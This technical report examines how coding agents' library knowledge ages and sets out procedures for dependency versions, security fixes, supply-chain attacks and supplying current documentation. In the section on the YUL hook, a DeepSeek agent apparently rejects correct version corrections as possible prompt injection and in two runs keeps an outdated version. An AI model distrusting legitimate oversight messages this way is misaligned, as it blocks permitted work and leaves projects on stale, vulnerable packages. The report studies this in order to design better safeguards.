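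Their test imitates deployment. It picks a random date t₀, trains a model on the preceding year of data, and measures its error at t₀ and again dT days later. The measure of ageing is the ratio of the two errors,

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as good as when it was new. Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated deployments with random dates and ages, and tested four types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, aviation, finance and weather. They found deterioration in 91% of the 128 combinations, even though they had left out datasets with abrupt changes.

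They also estimated the probability that a model of a given age still has less than twice its original error. This probability serves the same purpose as exp(−aR), the share of tasks without an outdated item, but it is based on measurements and needs no assumption about how fast things change.

Some of the measured curves rose slowly, and others went up and down with the seasons. In one dataset, a neural network predicted well for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. Other models kept a steady typical error, but the gap between their good and bad results grew. A smooth formula can't reproduce most of these shapes, which is a good reason to keep testing an agent even when the forecast shows little decline.

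Vela and colleagues could train thousands of small models, which nobody can do with a large language model. An operator can get a similar curve by testing one fixed model against successive releases of a library. The comparison with their results is limited, though, because their models lose accuracy when numerical patterns shift, whereas a coding agent's knowledge goes out of date when maintainers make specific, documented changes.

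Other studies have kept a model fixed and tested it on later data. *Dyport*, a benchmark for systems that predict undiscovered links between biomedical concepts, trained each system on data up to 2015 and tested it on every year from 2016 to 2022. Every system's performance declined gradually. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked language models about current medical guidelines and grouped the answers by the year of the guideline. Accuracy fell in a roughly straight line, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff.

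These curves don't confirm the exponential formula. When aR is small, 1 − exp(−aR) is almost equal to aR, so the formula also gives nearly a straight line, and many other formulas would fit as well. The medical result is better evidence for including a starting error rate, because accuracy was already falling for guidelines from before the cutoff.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proposes a similar theoretical approach, giving each fact its own decay term, which serves the same purpose as the rates rᵢ here. The term grows with the time since the cutoff, but stays near zero for a mathematical theorem and is large for the name of a country's president. The paper also states that more than half of time-dependent facts can go stale within months, citing a 2021 study by Lazaridou and colleagues. According to *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), that study measured how language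 models' performance falls on text from after their training period, not how many facts had changed. The "half within months" figure is therefore no basis for choosing a rate for software.

*Asking For An Old Friend* also summarises the FreshBench benchmark, in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about later events. If the same is true of code, an operator can't assume that the rate of decline measured on last year's model will apply to its successor.

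### Why a before-and-after score is not a yearly rate

Dividing a benchmark's score drop across a cutoff by the time elapsed does not give a meaningful R, for several reasons. In the Rust benchmark by Liang and colleagues, which compares APIs from before and after a cutoff, the average score without documentation fell from 56.1% to 32.5%. The middles of the two periods are about 14 months apart, so dividing the 23.6-point drop by that time would give roughly 20 points a year.

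Every task in the benchmark is about an API that changed, so the score measures how often a model handles a change, not how often changes occur. In a library with one change a year, a model could fail on every changed API and still be right about almost everything else.

Two scores also can't show whether performance falls steadily after the cutoff or drops once at the cutoff and then stays level. Results for individual models in the Rust benchmark suggest that a single drop is at least as plausible as a steady decline. DeepSeek-V3 solved 34.1% of the tasks that used the later APIs, which came out 2 to 6 months after its cutoff. The same APIs came out 11 to 15 months after o1-mini's cutoff, and it solved 30.5%, only 3.6 points less despite the nine extra months. With 220 tasks, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the difference could be chance, and the two models differ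 in other ways too.

Whether a model's scores fall after its training cutoff can depend on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models over 26 months with questions based on research papers. Scores fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions, but not on questions that a language model had written from the same papers. Having a language model rephrase programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench also removed a decline that earlier work had reported.

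Some declines come from memorised answers. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested a coding agent on real Linux kernel bugs, some fixed by developers before the model's cutoff and some after. More of the agent's repairs were almost the same as the developers' own for bugs fixed before the cutoff. The model may have seen the developers' repairs in training, and if so, part of the difference is not due to changes in the kernel.

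Testing one model on several dated versions of a library can produce a yearly rate, if the tasks are of the same kind for each version and represent the project's ordinary work. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks with the version current at its effective cutoff, and 60% with the version released a year later. If the extra failures all come from outdated items, then exp(−R) = 60/80 and R = ln(80/60), or about 0.29 a year. This R counts only changes that make a task fail, so it will be lower than one based on release notes. Checking whether the decline is steady requires testing at least one more version.

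### Turning the estimate into a review date

To set a review date, an operator first decides what share p of tasks may contain an uncaught outdated item. Solving the formula for the age gives the greatest acceptable knowledge age:

a = −ln(1 − p) / ((1 − c)R).

The table applies this to Claude Fable 5.2, counting from its declared cutoff, the end of June 2026. It assumes a 5% limit and checks that catch 90% of changes. The values of R are illustrative.

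| R per year | Greatest acceptable age | Review date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20.5 months | mid-March 2028 |
| 0.6 | 10.3 months | early May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5.1 months | early December 2026 |

Someone who knows R only to within a factor of two should use the earliest of these dates. Reviewing too early means one unnecessary test, whereas reviewing 15 months late could leave many uncaught errors in the code. An error in the age would also shift these dates. If the effective cutoff were ten months before the declared one, as Pęzik and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-120B, the review date in the middle row would move to July 2026, before Anthropic released the model.

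The review date also moves earlier if the agent starts with a nonzero error rate. If 3% of tasks already contain an uncaught version error at age zero, only about 2 percentage points of the 5% limit remain, and the acceptable age in the middle row falls from 10.3 months to about four. If the starting rate is above the limit, no review date is early enough, and the operator has to improve the checks or raise the limit before relying on the agent.

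The forecast's inputs also go out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used monthly LiveCodeBench results to predict how well models would do on later months' problems. After the researchers grouped closely related models, the average error was about 8 percentage points when predicting from the previous month's results and 19 points when using results a year old. LiveCodeBench doesn't test library versions, so these error figures don't apply directly to this forecast. They are still a good reason to repeat the measurements at least once a year, even for a slow-moving project whose calculated date is 2028.

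Some events should trigger an early review: a new major version of an important dependency, a planned upgrade, a shutdown notice for a web service the project uses, or a change of model.

At the review, the operator can replace the estimated R with one calculated from the project's own record. If reviewers examine 200 tasks that the agent completed when its knowledge was six months old, and find an outdated item in 30 of them, the share is 15% and R is −ln(0.85)/0.5, or about 0.33 a year. This is a minimum, because the reviewers will have missed some silent errors. If the agent had documentation or other help during those tasks, this R already reflects that help, and the next review date will be too late if someone later removes the help.

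## Keeping outdated and vulnerable dependencies out

When an agent adds a package, it also has to choose a version, and a version number learned in training can be a security risk even if the code works. Suppose the maintainers of a package fix a flaw and publish the new release with an *advisory*, a public notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Attackers also read advisories to learn which versions to look for. If the fix came out after the model's training cutoff, the model may still write the number of an earlier release, and the package manager will install exactly that release, even if the fixed one has been available for months.

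An agent can also miss a fix released before its training cutoff, because models tend to specify dependency versions that were already old when their training data ended.

A version can also become vulnerable without any change to its code, because people keep finding old flaws. According to Next.js (2026), the web framework Next.js had 6 advisories in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 17 November. About 70% of the 2026 flaws were in code at least a year old. The maintainers attribute the increase mainly to AI, which has made such flaws much easier to find. A model may therefore remember a version that had no advisories when the model's training data ended but has many today.

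### A Next.js fix from after the cutoff

The Next.js maintainers published four security releases in seven weeks. The table is based on *August 2026 Security Release*, *Next.js Security Update for a Critical Upstream Issue* and *September 2026 Security Release*, all by Story, Rahal and Silbermann (2026), and on The Hacker News' *Next.js Ships Out-of-Band Patch for Two Critical RCE Flaws* (2026).

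| Date in 2026 | Fixed versions | Most serious flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August | 16.3.3 and 15.5.24 | two critical |
| 22 September | 16.3.6 (15.x did not have the flaw) | one critical |
| 30 September | 16.3.8 and 15.5.27 | one high |
| 14 October | 16.4.1 and 15.5.28 | two critical, one high |

Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Opus 5, so all four releases came after its training data ended. A newer model would not have solved the problem, because Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), three weeks before the October fixes.

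Suppose that on 15 October an agent running on Opus 5 sets up a new website and writes `"next": "16.0.0"` in the manifest. npm installs 16.0.0, although 16.4.1 came out the day before. Version 16.0.0 has all three October flaws. Two can let an attacker run code on the server without logging in, and Vercel, the company behind Next.js, rated each 9.5 out of 10 for severity. The third lets an attacker keep a server process so busy that it stops handling other requests.

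Whether an attacker can use these flaws depends on the site. The denial-of-service flaw is a risk for any site that uses the framework's App Router and has at least one Server Action, a server function that the browser can call. One of the code-execution flaws requires an optional caching feature and a cached function that returns more than one block of binary data. The other requires the site to process an attacker's SVG image on a common type of Linux system. Next.js optimises SVG files only if a developer turns this on, but it also uses the same image library to draw social-media previews. Vercel recommends upgrading regardless of whether a site meets these conditions.

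The agent's own work wouldn't reveal the problem, because the site builds and the tests pass. Next.js 16.4 and later print a warning when the installed version has a known vulnerability, but 16.0.0 predates that check. The agent could have avoided the mistake by writing `^16.0.0`, npm's notation for any 16.x release from 16.0.0 onwards. A fresh installation would then have used 16.4.1.

A newer version is usually safer, but not always. The flaw fixed on 22 September affected versions from 16.2.0 up to, but not including, 16.3.6, so 16.0.0 did not have it. Upgrading one package may not be enough. To fix the SVG flaw on the 15.x line, a project needs both Next.js 15.5.28 and version 0.35.5 or later of `sharp`, the image package that Next.js uses.

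On the 16.x line, a project that had every published fix on 25 August stayed up to date for 28 days. The next release stayed up to date for 8 days and the one after that for 14. No developer trains new models that often, so an agent has to look up the current version when it installs the package.

### How often agents write stale versions

In *YUL*, Sharma and colleagues measured how often agents choose outdated versions and tested a hook that stops them. They took the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems: Maven, GitHub Actions, PyPI, npm, Go modules and Cargo (Rust's package manager). For each package, a coding agent wrote a one-line feature request, which the researchers reviewed. The requests never mention a dependency. For example, one asks for a Python project for heavy numerical array and matrix computations, and the agent being tested decides whether to use NumPy.

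Claude Opus 5.5 did the tasks in the Claude Code harness, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did them in the OpenCode harness. Each model did every task three times with the hook and three times without it, for a total of 720 runs. The results exclude runs in which the agent never declared the expected package, for example because it wrote the feature itself.

A declaration counted as stale if it excluded the package's latest release as of 2 October 2026. For example, if the latest release of requests is 2.34.2, `requests==2.31.0` is stale but `requests>=2.31.0` is not. The table shows the results without the hook.

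| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go modules | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on GitHub Actions. Without it, Opus wrote a stale version in 12 of 116 runs (10%) and DeepSeek in 24 of 109 (22%). The 100% rate for GitHub Actions is less alarming than it looks, because both agents wrote moving tags such as `@v4`, so their workflows can still receive fixes if the maintainers continue to support version 4.

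The effective sample is smaller than the number of runs. Opus wrote a stale version in exactly 14 runs in each of the three rounds, which suggests that repeating a task mostly produced the same answer. The npm result covers only about three packages. The study also didn't measure how many of the stale versions had known vulnerabilities.

### Why package-manager commands help

An agent can let the package manager choose the version. When an agent runs `npm install react`, npm looks up the latest release in the registry, installs it and records the version number in the manifest. The agent only has to supply the package's name. `uv add` does the same for Python, `cargo add` for Rust and `go get` with `@latest` for Go. The agents used such commands in most PyPI and npm runs, and in a few PyPI runs they typed an open-ended range, which also allows the latest release. An agent loses this protection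 if it adds a version number from memory, as in `npm install react@19.3.1`.

The stale Cargo versions came from runs in which the agents typed a version number into the manifest. GitHub Actions has no command for adding a component, so both agents wrote version tags from memory. For Maven, Opus checked the registry's metadata file in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek queried Maven Central in 14, mostly for the Spring Boot framework's version, and typed other versions from memory. It wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit in all three runs of one task, when the latest was 6.1.3.

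Looking up the version doesn't always work. DeepSeek twice used a Maven search service whose index was out of date. In another run it found that the latest MySQL connector was 26.7.0, the first release under a new numbering scheme, and chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Some old versions were sensible choices. Both agents used an older release of a Go package because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. For a project that had to run on Java 7, they usually chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21. The study counts these versions as stale too, so its rates include some choices that weren't mistakes.

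### How the YUL hook works

The hook checks every version before it reaches the project:

1. The agent tries to save a manifest, or to run a command that installs a particular version. The harness runs the hook before carrying out the request.
2. The hook reads each dependency and looks up its latest release in the registry.
3. It blocks the request if a dependency names an older release, has a range that excludes the latest one, or does not exist. The agent receives a message with the correction for each.
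4. The agent tries again, and the hook repeats the check.

For example, a Python manifest might list `numpy==1.26.4`, `pandas<3` and a package called `numpyfast`. The hook's message gives 2.5.4 as the version for NumPy and `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0` as the suggested range for pandas. It also flags `numpyfast`, which is not on PyPI, for the agent to replace.

With the hook on, Opus first wrote a stale version in 42 of 144 valid runs and DeepSeek in 54 of 148. The counts without the hook were also 42 and 54, by coincidence. After the hook's message, 39 of the 42 Opus runs and 52 of the 54 DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release. These figures cover only the package each task was about. In one DeepSeek run, the hook corrected four components of a workflow, which counts as one success.

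For GitHub Actions, the hook replaces a tag such as `@v4` with the identifier of a specific commit. Nobody can change the code behind that identifier, which protects the project if an attacker takes over the action. But the project stops receiving fixes automatically, so it needs an update bot or regular checks for new versions.

Sharma and colleagues describe the design as a guarantee against stale dependencies, but the prototype did not meet that guarantee in five runs. Two Opus runs declared an old version of a Windows package in a part of the Cargo manifest that the hook could not read, and another kept an old version for compatibility. The parsing problem would be worse in manifests that are themselves programs, such as Python's `setup.py`, because no parser can handle every way of building a list in code.

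### When a correction looks like an attack

The two DeepSeek failures happened because the model didn't trust the hook's messages. The messages recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs the model's reasoning raised the possibility of a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool's output. In one of those runs it wrote, "v7 doesn't exist. This could be a prompt injection attempt". The version did exist, so the model's outdated knowledge led it to reject the information that would have corrected it.

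Most of these runs still ended on the right version, in some cases after the model checked the suggested commits against GitHub's official tags. Opus never raised the suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the harness, since Claude Code marks the message as hook output, and its system prompt gives such messages the same standing as the user's own. OpenCode returns the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without indicating who wrote it. But the two agents also used different models, so the study can't separate the effect of the label from that of the model.

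Teaching an agent to obey any text that recommends a version would be dangerous, because an attacker could write such text. It is safer to describe the hook in the system prompt and have each of its messages link to a registry page where the agent can confirm the version.

### What a version check leaves open

Sharma and colleagues measured which version the agent declared, not whether the resulting code worked. The model may still call a current package in an outdated way, and the earlier tests of models on changing libraries show how often this happens. Correcting the version can even cause such errors. If a model learned NumPy mainly from 1.x code, replacing 1.26.4 with 2.5.4 moves the project further from the code the model learned. Anyone who installs a hook like this should run the project's tests after each correction.

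The declared version may also differ from the installed one. A range such as `>=2.31.0` passes the check, but an old lock file can still keep the project on 2.31.0.

The study also didn't test whether a simple instruction would be enough. A guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends telling agents to prefer the latest stable release, and Sharma and colleagues reply that an instruction can't enforce anything. That is true, but without runs that used only an instruction, nobody can say how much the hook adds. Telling agents to use package-manager commands wherever they exist takes almost no effort and might prevent most of the stale Cargo versions.

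### Vulnerable versions in real pull requests

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects, drawn from 33,596 pull requests (proposed sets of edits) by coding agents and 6,618 by people. For each package added or updated, the study checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request opened.

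| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| With a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a fixed version already existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, the fix needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed by other changes | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people did, and left the projects with a net 98 more vulnerabilities. When agents chose a vulnerable version, a safe one was usually available. Their vulnerable choices were also harder to fix, since more than a third needed a major upgrade. This is consistent with agents remembering versions from an old major line, although the study did not test this explanation.

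The difference between −98 and +1,316 is weaker evidence about agents' judgement than it seems. About four-fifths of it comes from the larger number of fixes by people, and one-fifth from the vulnerabilities that agents introduced. The study did not match the tasks, so people may have done more of the security upgrades. Human pull requests also averaged almost ten dependency changes each, compared with 1.6 for agents, and a few bulk upgrades could account for many of the fixes. Critical flaws made up a larger share of people's vulnerable choices than of agents' (23% against 12%). Comparing the 2.46% and 1.64% rates is fairer, but these also come from different tasks.

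It is unclear how often agents face this decision. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) used the same collection and found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a dependency, with 2,128 additions in total. The figures from Singla and colleagues imply about 24,000 additions. Their study covered more ecosystems, but that is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. Both teams extracted dependencies with text patterns, which may miss or overcount some.

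Twist and Zhang praise the agents for stating a version for 75% of the packages they added. Stating a version makes a project easier to reproduce, but it only helps security if the version is safe. An exact version recalled from training data can be worse than none, because the package manager normally installs the latest release when no version is given.

The agents in this collection date from 2025, so current models may choose better. The work is growing in any case. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on software security, in which 60% said that AI tools had increased the number of external dependencies in their code. (The article's writer runs a company that sponsored the survey.)

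### Invented package names

Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker can register a package name that a model often invents and upload malicious code under it. The next agent to install the package will run that code.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on eight small open models, which were asked to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. Without a defence, 29.7% of the recommended names were invented, averaged over all models and languages. Retrieval, which adds matching entries from the package registry to the prompt, was the best defence on average and reduced the rate to 18.1%. It had the lowest rate in 19 of 32 combinations of model and language, but it made seven of the eight models worse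 for JavaScript, probably because of how the search over npm's packages worked. When prompts already contained made-up names, the share of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points.

These models have between one and eight billion parameters, and the rates don't apply to the large models that most coding agents use. For commercial models, Djire and colleagues cite an earlier finding of at least 5.2%, which is also old. They also show that past studies of Python overestimated the rate by as much as 9.4 points by counting built-in modules such as `os` as invented because they are not on PyPI.

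None of the seven defences reduced the rate to zero, and one, DoLa, raised the average to 38.0%. A program can check with certainty whether a package name is in the registry. Sharma and colleagues tested such a check by telling Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up. The agent complied, but the hook blocked the edit.

The check works only until an attacker registers the name. The package then exists and may have no advisory against it. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious npm packages, some of which had no advisory. It is therefore worth having a person confirm that any package new to a project is the intended one, or keeping a list of approved packages.

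### Update bots and waiting periods

Many projects already use an update bot, such as Renovate or GitHub's Dependabot. The bot checks the project's manifest on a schedule and opens a pull request when a newer version of a dependency is available. Sharma and colleagues point out that this pull request comes too late for a coding agent, which may install and run a stale package within seconds of choosing it. The bot can check the version only after someone has pushed it to the repository. Projects still need bots, because a version that is current when installed will eventually go out of date.

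Installing every update as soon as it is released is also risky. On 31 March 2026, attackers used a stolen npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular library for web requests. These versions installed software for controlling the victim's computer remotely. A *cooldown* is a waiting period between a release and its installation that gives other people time to discover such an attack.

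*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April 2026. Seven days was by far the most common delay. GitHub has since made three days the default for ordinary updates, while security updates remain immediate. Tanaka and colleagues stress that their study doesn't show that either period is best, and they did not measure how many attacks a delay prevents.

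A cooldown needs testing once it is set up. One project wrote `default: 4` where Dependabot expected `default-days: 4`, so it had no delay. Two others used a setting that Dependabot did not yet support for Docker, which stopped Dependabot from running.

Dependabot's cooldown applies to the bot's own pull requests. It has no effect on a coding agent that runs `npm install`, so an operator also has to set a delay in the package manager. npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv all offer one.

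### Choosing a version policy

The YUL hook requires the latest release, however recent, so it conflicts with a cooldown. On the day of the axios attack, such a hook could have steered an agent from a safe version to a malicious one. The table shows, for two cases, that the alternatives have weaknesses too. In the Next.js case, the project is on version 15.5.27 the day after the October fixes came out.

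| Policy | Next.js on 15 October | axios during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always the latest release | moves to 16.4.1, which has the fixes but is a major upgrade | installs the malicious version |
| Seven-day wait for everything | stays vulnerable until 21 October | avoids it if someone discovers the attack within a week |
| Any version without a known vulnerability | moves to 15.5.28 and a newer `sharp` | may install it until a database lists it |
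| Seven-day wait, except for security fixes | moves to 15.5.28 and a newer `sharp` | avoids it if someone discovers the attack within a week |

Waiting before installing new releases, except for security fixes, works best in both cases. Security fixes should be identified from an advisory database, not from the package's own release notes, because an attacker who controls the package could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

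Rules based on known vulnerabilities have the advantage of leaving compatible versions alone. Version 15.5.28 has the October fixes and spares the project a major upgrade, but it is stale by the YUL definition because 16.4.1 exists. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier hook of this kind, which rejects `pip install` commands for misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. It caught 10 of 11 simulated attacks, but it checks only commands, so it would miss a version that an agent types into a manifest.

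Advisory databases are never complete, and the newest release can have flaws that only its maintainers know about. *Upcoming Next.js Security Update for Upstream Vulnerabilities* (Story, Rahal and Silbermann, 2026) announced the October fixes six days before their release, and the maintainers had postponed two of them from September. During that time, nobody could install a version without those flaws.

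Deliberately pinning a dependency for compatibility is reasonable as long as someone reviews the pin, because maintainers eventually stop fixing old versions. The Next.js fixes due on 15 December, for example, will be for the 16.5 line, which the maintainers planned to open on 2 December. *Upcoming Next.js December Security Release* (Imm, Mohammad and Rahal, 2026) gave two weeks' notice instead of the usual one week because some teams need extra time to test the minor upgrade. In the OpenSSF survey, the most common reason for delaying a fix was fear of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). Small, regular upgrades make an urgent fix less likely to break something.

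### A procedure for each dependency

The following procedure combines these rules. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Check whether the standard library or a package already in the project can do the job. A package that the agent doesn't add needs no updates.
2. Look up the name in the official registry. If the package is new to the project, have a person approve it or check it against a list of approved packages.
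3. Get the available versions from the registry through the package manager, and ignore any number the model remembers. For Maven and GitHub Actions, where agents tend to type versions by hand, query the registry's metadata or the official tags.
4. Decide on a release line. A new project should normally use the latest stable one. An existing project can stay on its current line while the maintainers still publish security fixes for it.
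5. Within that line, choose the newest release that is older than the waiting period. Three to seven days is a common choice.
6. Check that version and its indirect dependencies against an advisory database. If the version is vulnerable and a fixed one exists, install the fixed one immediately, even if it came out today.
7. If compatibility rules out every fixed version, stop and ask a person. Anyone who accepts the risk should record the reason, whether the project uses the vulnerable feature, and a date for looking at the decision again.
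8. Install the package, save the lock file, and run the build and the tests. The agent should read the documentation for the installed version before it writes code that calls the package.
9. Let an update bot and a daily vulnerability check take over. Contracts and laws may set deadlines for fixing what they find.

Suppose an agent adds Next.js to a new project on 15 October. At step 5 it finds that 16.4.1 is only one day old, so it chooses an earlier 16.x release instead. At step 6 it finds that the earlier release has two critical flaws that 16.4.1 fixes, so it installs 16.4.1 without waiting.

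A hook can enforce steps 2, 3, 5 and 6, because they need only the registry, release dates and an advisory database. It should read the manifest as well as the commands, and block the request if it can't parse a declaration. To allow deliberate pins, it can check a file of approved exceptions with expiry dates. The agent must not be able to edit that file, or it could approve its own exceptions.

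## Supplying current documentation, and when retraining helps

Installing the right version of a package doesn't teach a model how to use it. An operator can supply the missing facts in the model's context, or can retrain or replace the model. Supplying the facts is cheaper and works immediately, and in tests it accounts for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning, the kind of retraining best supported by evidence, mainly makes a model better at using the facts it is given.

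### Four sources of current information

An agent can read the package installed in the project, documentation for that version, web pages, or an instruction file that people keep in the project.

| Source | How current | Cost | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed package | always matches the code the agent will run | a few commands, though source files can be long | no help with hosted services; seldom explains what replaced an old function |
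| Version-matched documentation | as current as the copy for that release | often thousands of tokens per library | copy for the wrong version; mistakes in the documentation |
| Web search | can include today's changes | several extra steps and long pages | old tutorials; advice for another version |
| Project instruction file | as of the last edit | part of every request to the model | nobody updates it; it grows too long |

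For libraries, the installed package is the best place to start. In Python, `help(torch.linalg.lstsq)` prints the function's documentation from the installed release, including the order of the arguments A and B. Many JavaScript packages include type declarations that list each function's parameters. Using the installed package works equally well for a project on a five-year-old version, where a web page about the latest release would mislead the agent.

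Some maintainers now ship the full documentation with the code. Next.js has done this since version 16.2, so the agent's copy of the documentation changes whenever the project upgrades Next.js. Since version 16.3, the development server also adds a short block to `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that many agents load at the start of a session. The block warns that APIs may differ from the agent's training data and names the folder to read before writing code.

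For other libraries, an agent can use a service such as Context7, which supplies current documentation on request. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had agents write programs that evaluate other agents, and found that access to this documentation was critical to getting the programs to run. It gave the correct data format and class structure.

How the documentation reaches the agent also matters. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares several methods on Next.js 16 features that were missing from the models' training data. Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tests. Offering the documentation as a skill, a package of instructions that the agent can choose to load, left the rate at 53%, because the agent did not open it in 56% of cases. Explicitly instructing the agent to use the skill raised the rate to 79%. Placing an index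 of the documentation files in `AGENTS.md` raised it to 100%.

Vercel was testing documentation for its own framework. Its percentages are consistent with a suite of 19 tasks, so the increase from 79% to 100% would be a difference of four tasks. The wording of the instruction also changed the results. The agent missed a required change to the project's configuration file when told to open the skill first, but made the change when told to explore the project first.

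The 8 KB index contained only file names and locations. At about four characters per token, that is 2,000 tokens, or 200,000 over a session with 100 requests to the model. Vercel's first version was 40 KB, which would use a million tokens over the same session. Providers usually charge less for repeated text, but it still takes up space in the prompt. An instruction file should therefore point to the documentation and add only what the documentation can't contain, such as the reason a project must stay on SciPy 1.7.

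Agents already use instruction files heavily. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real coding sessions in which agents searched, read or edited project documentation 3,033 times. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these interactions and API references for 1.3%. The study could not detect when agents read web pages or documentation inside source code, so they may have looked up APIs there. Even so, an outdated line in an instruction file is likely to be read in more sessions than an outdated API page.

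### When documentation contradicts the model's memory

A *context-memory conflict* occurs when a model's prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Both affect the model's next word. If a few lines of documentation show the new call but thousands of training examples show the old one, the model may still write the old one.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* measures how often it does. The researchers collected 270 changes to Python libraries from releases after December 2023: 128 modified APIs, 97 new ones and 45 deprecated or removed ones. They asked 11 models with earlier cutoffs to write a short program demonstrating each change. One version of the prompt contained only a brief description of the change, and another added the API's documentation, with the signature, parameters and notes on use.

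The first measure was adoption, meaning whether the program used the change at all. A language model labeled programs for adoption, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran each program that had adopted the change with the library version that introduced it.

| | Description only | With documentation | With documentation and self-check |
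|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the change | 74.64% | 92.87% | about 95% |
| Ran, among those that adopted it | 42.55% | 66.36% | about 74% |
| Adopted it and ran, among all programs | 34% | 58% | 67% |

The second row leaves out programs that ignored the change, because a program can run using some other API, so 66.36% is not the overall success rate. The last row, added up from the study's detailed results, shows that even with full documentation, about four programs in ten either ignored the change or failed to run.

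The prompt for the last column had the model reason about the documentation first and then check its own program. The model had to confirm that the old function was gone, that the call had every required parameter and no invented ones, and that the code was valid Python. Most of the improvement came from this check, even though the model could not run any code, and the check helped most with modified and new APIs.

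Models adopted new APIs more often than modified ones (97% against 87%, with documentation). A new function usually has a new name, which is easy to notice, but a modified function keeps its name, so the model writes the parameters it learned in training. In 43.4% of the remaining adoption failures on modified APIs, the model called the right function but did not apply the change to its parameters.

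Once a model had adopted the change, modified and new APIs were about equally hard. On average, the published results show that programs ran 58% of the time for modified APIs and 64% for new ones, but almost all of the difference comes from one model, CodeLlama-13B, whose programs for modified APIs ran only 14% of the time. Without it, both averages are about 63%.

New names can cause conflicts too. NumPy 2.0 introduced `numpy.unique_values`, which resembles the much older `numpy.unique`. GPT-4o mini had the documentation for the new function in its prompt, but called the old one and used `unique_values` as the name of a variable.

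Current agents would probably do better than these percentages suggest. All the models tested had cutoffs in 2023 or earlier, most were small, and none could run its code and correct it. After the self-check, 48% of the programs that adopted a change but failed to run had errors unrelated to the change, such as invalid syntax, and current models rarely make such errors. Current agents may well still have trouble with changed parameters, since GPT-5.4 mixed up versions when recalling signatures in LibEvoBench, although that test gave it no documentation.

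### Examples and signatures

Documentation can run to many pages, so it helps to know which parts a model needs. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) supplied the parts separately in *NovelAPIBench*. Most of their results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on 1,670 tasks involving 856 new or changed Python APIs. The model had to complete a program and passed only if the code ran and called the intended API in the same way as a reference solution.

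| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Explanation in prose | 3.2% |
| Name of the API | 20.4% |
| Signature (name, parameters, defaults) | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Examples and signature | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

The last row combines the signature, examples, explanation and source code. The first row is close to zero because Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that the model had failed three times without help. They also dropped tasks that a stronger model could not solve even with all the information supplied. The figures are therefore useful for comparing kinds of information, but not as success rates for ordinary work.

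The prose explanation did so badly because it seldom led the model to call the right function. Only 14% of the answers called it, compared with 88% when the model had examples. An example shows the function's name, its arguments and the surrounding code.

The benchmark somewhat favours supplying examples, because the language model that wrote the tasks was shown the same examples. When Liu and colleagues substituted fresh ones, the success rate fell from 67.8% to 61.0% on the tasks they could compare, which was still 16.5 points higher than with signatures alone.

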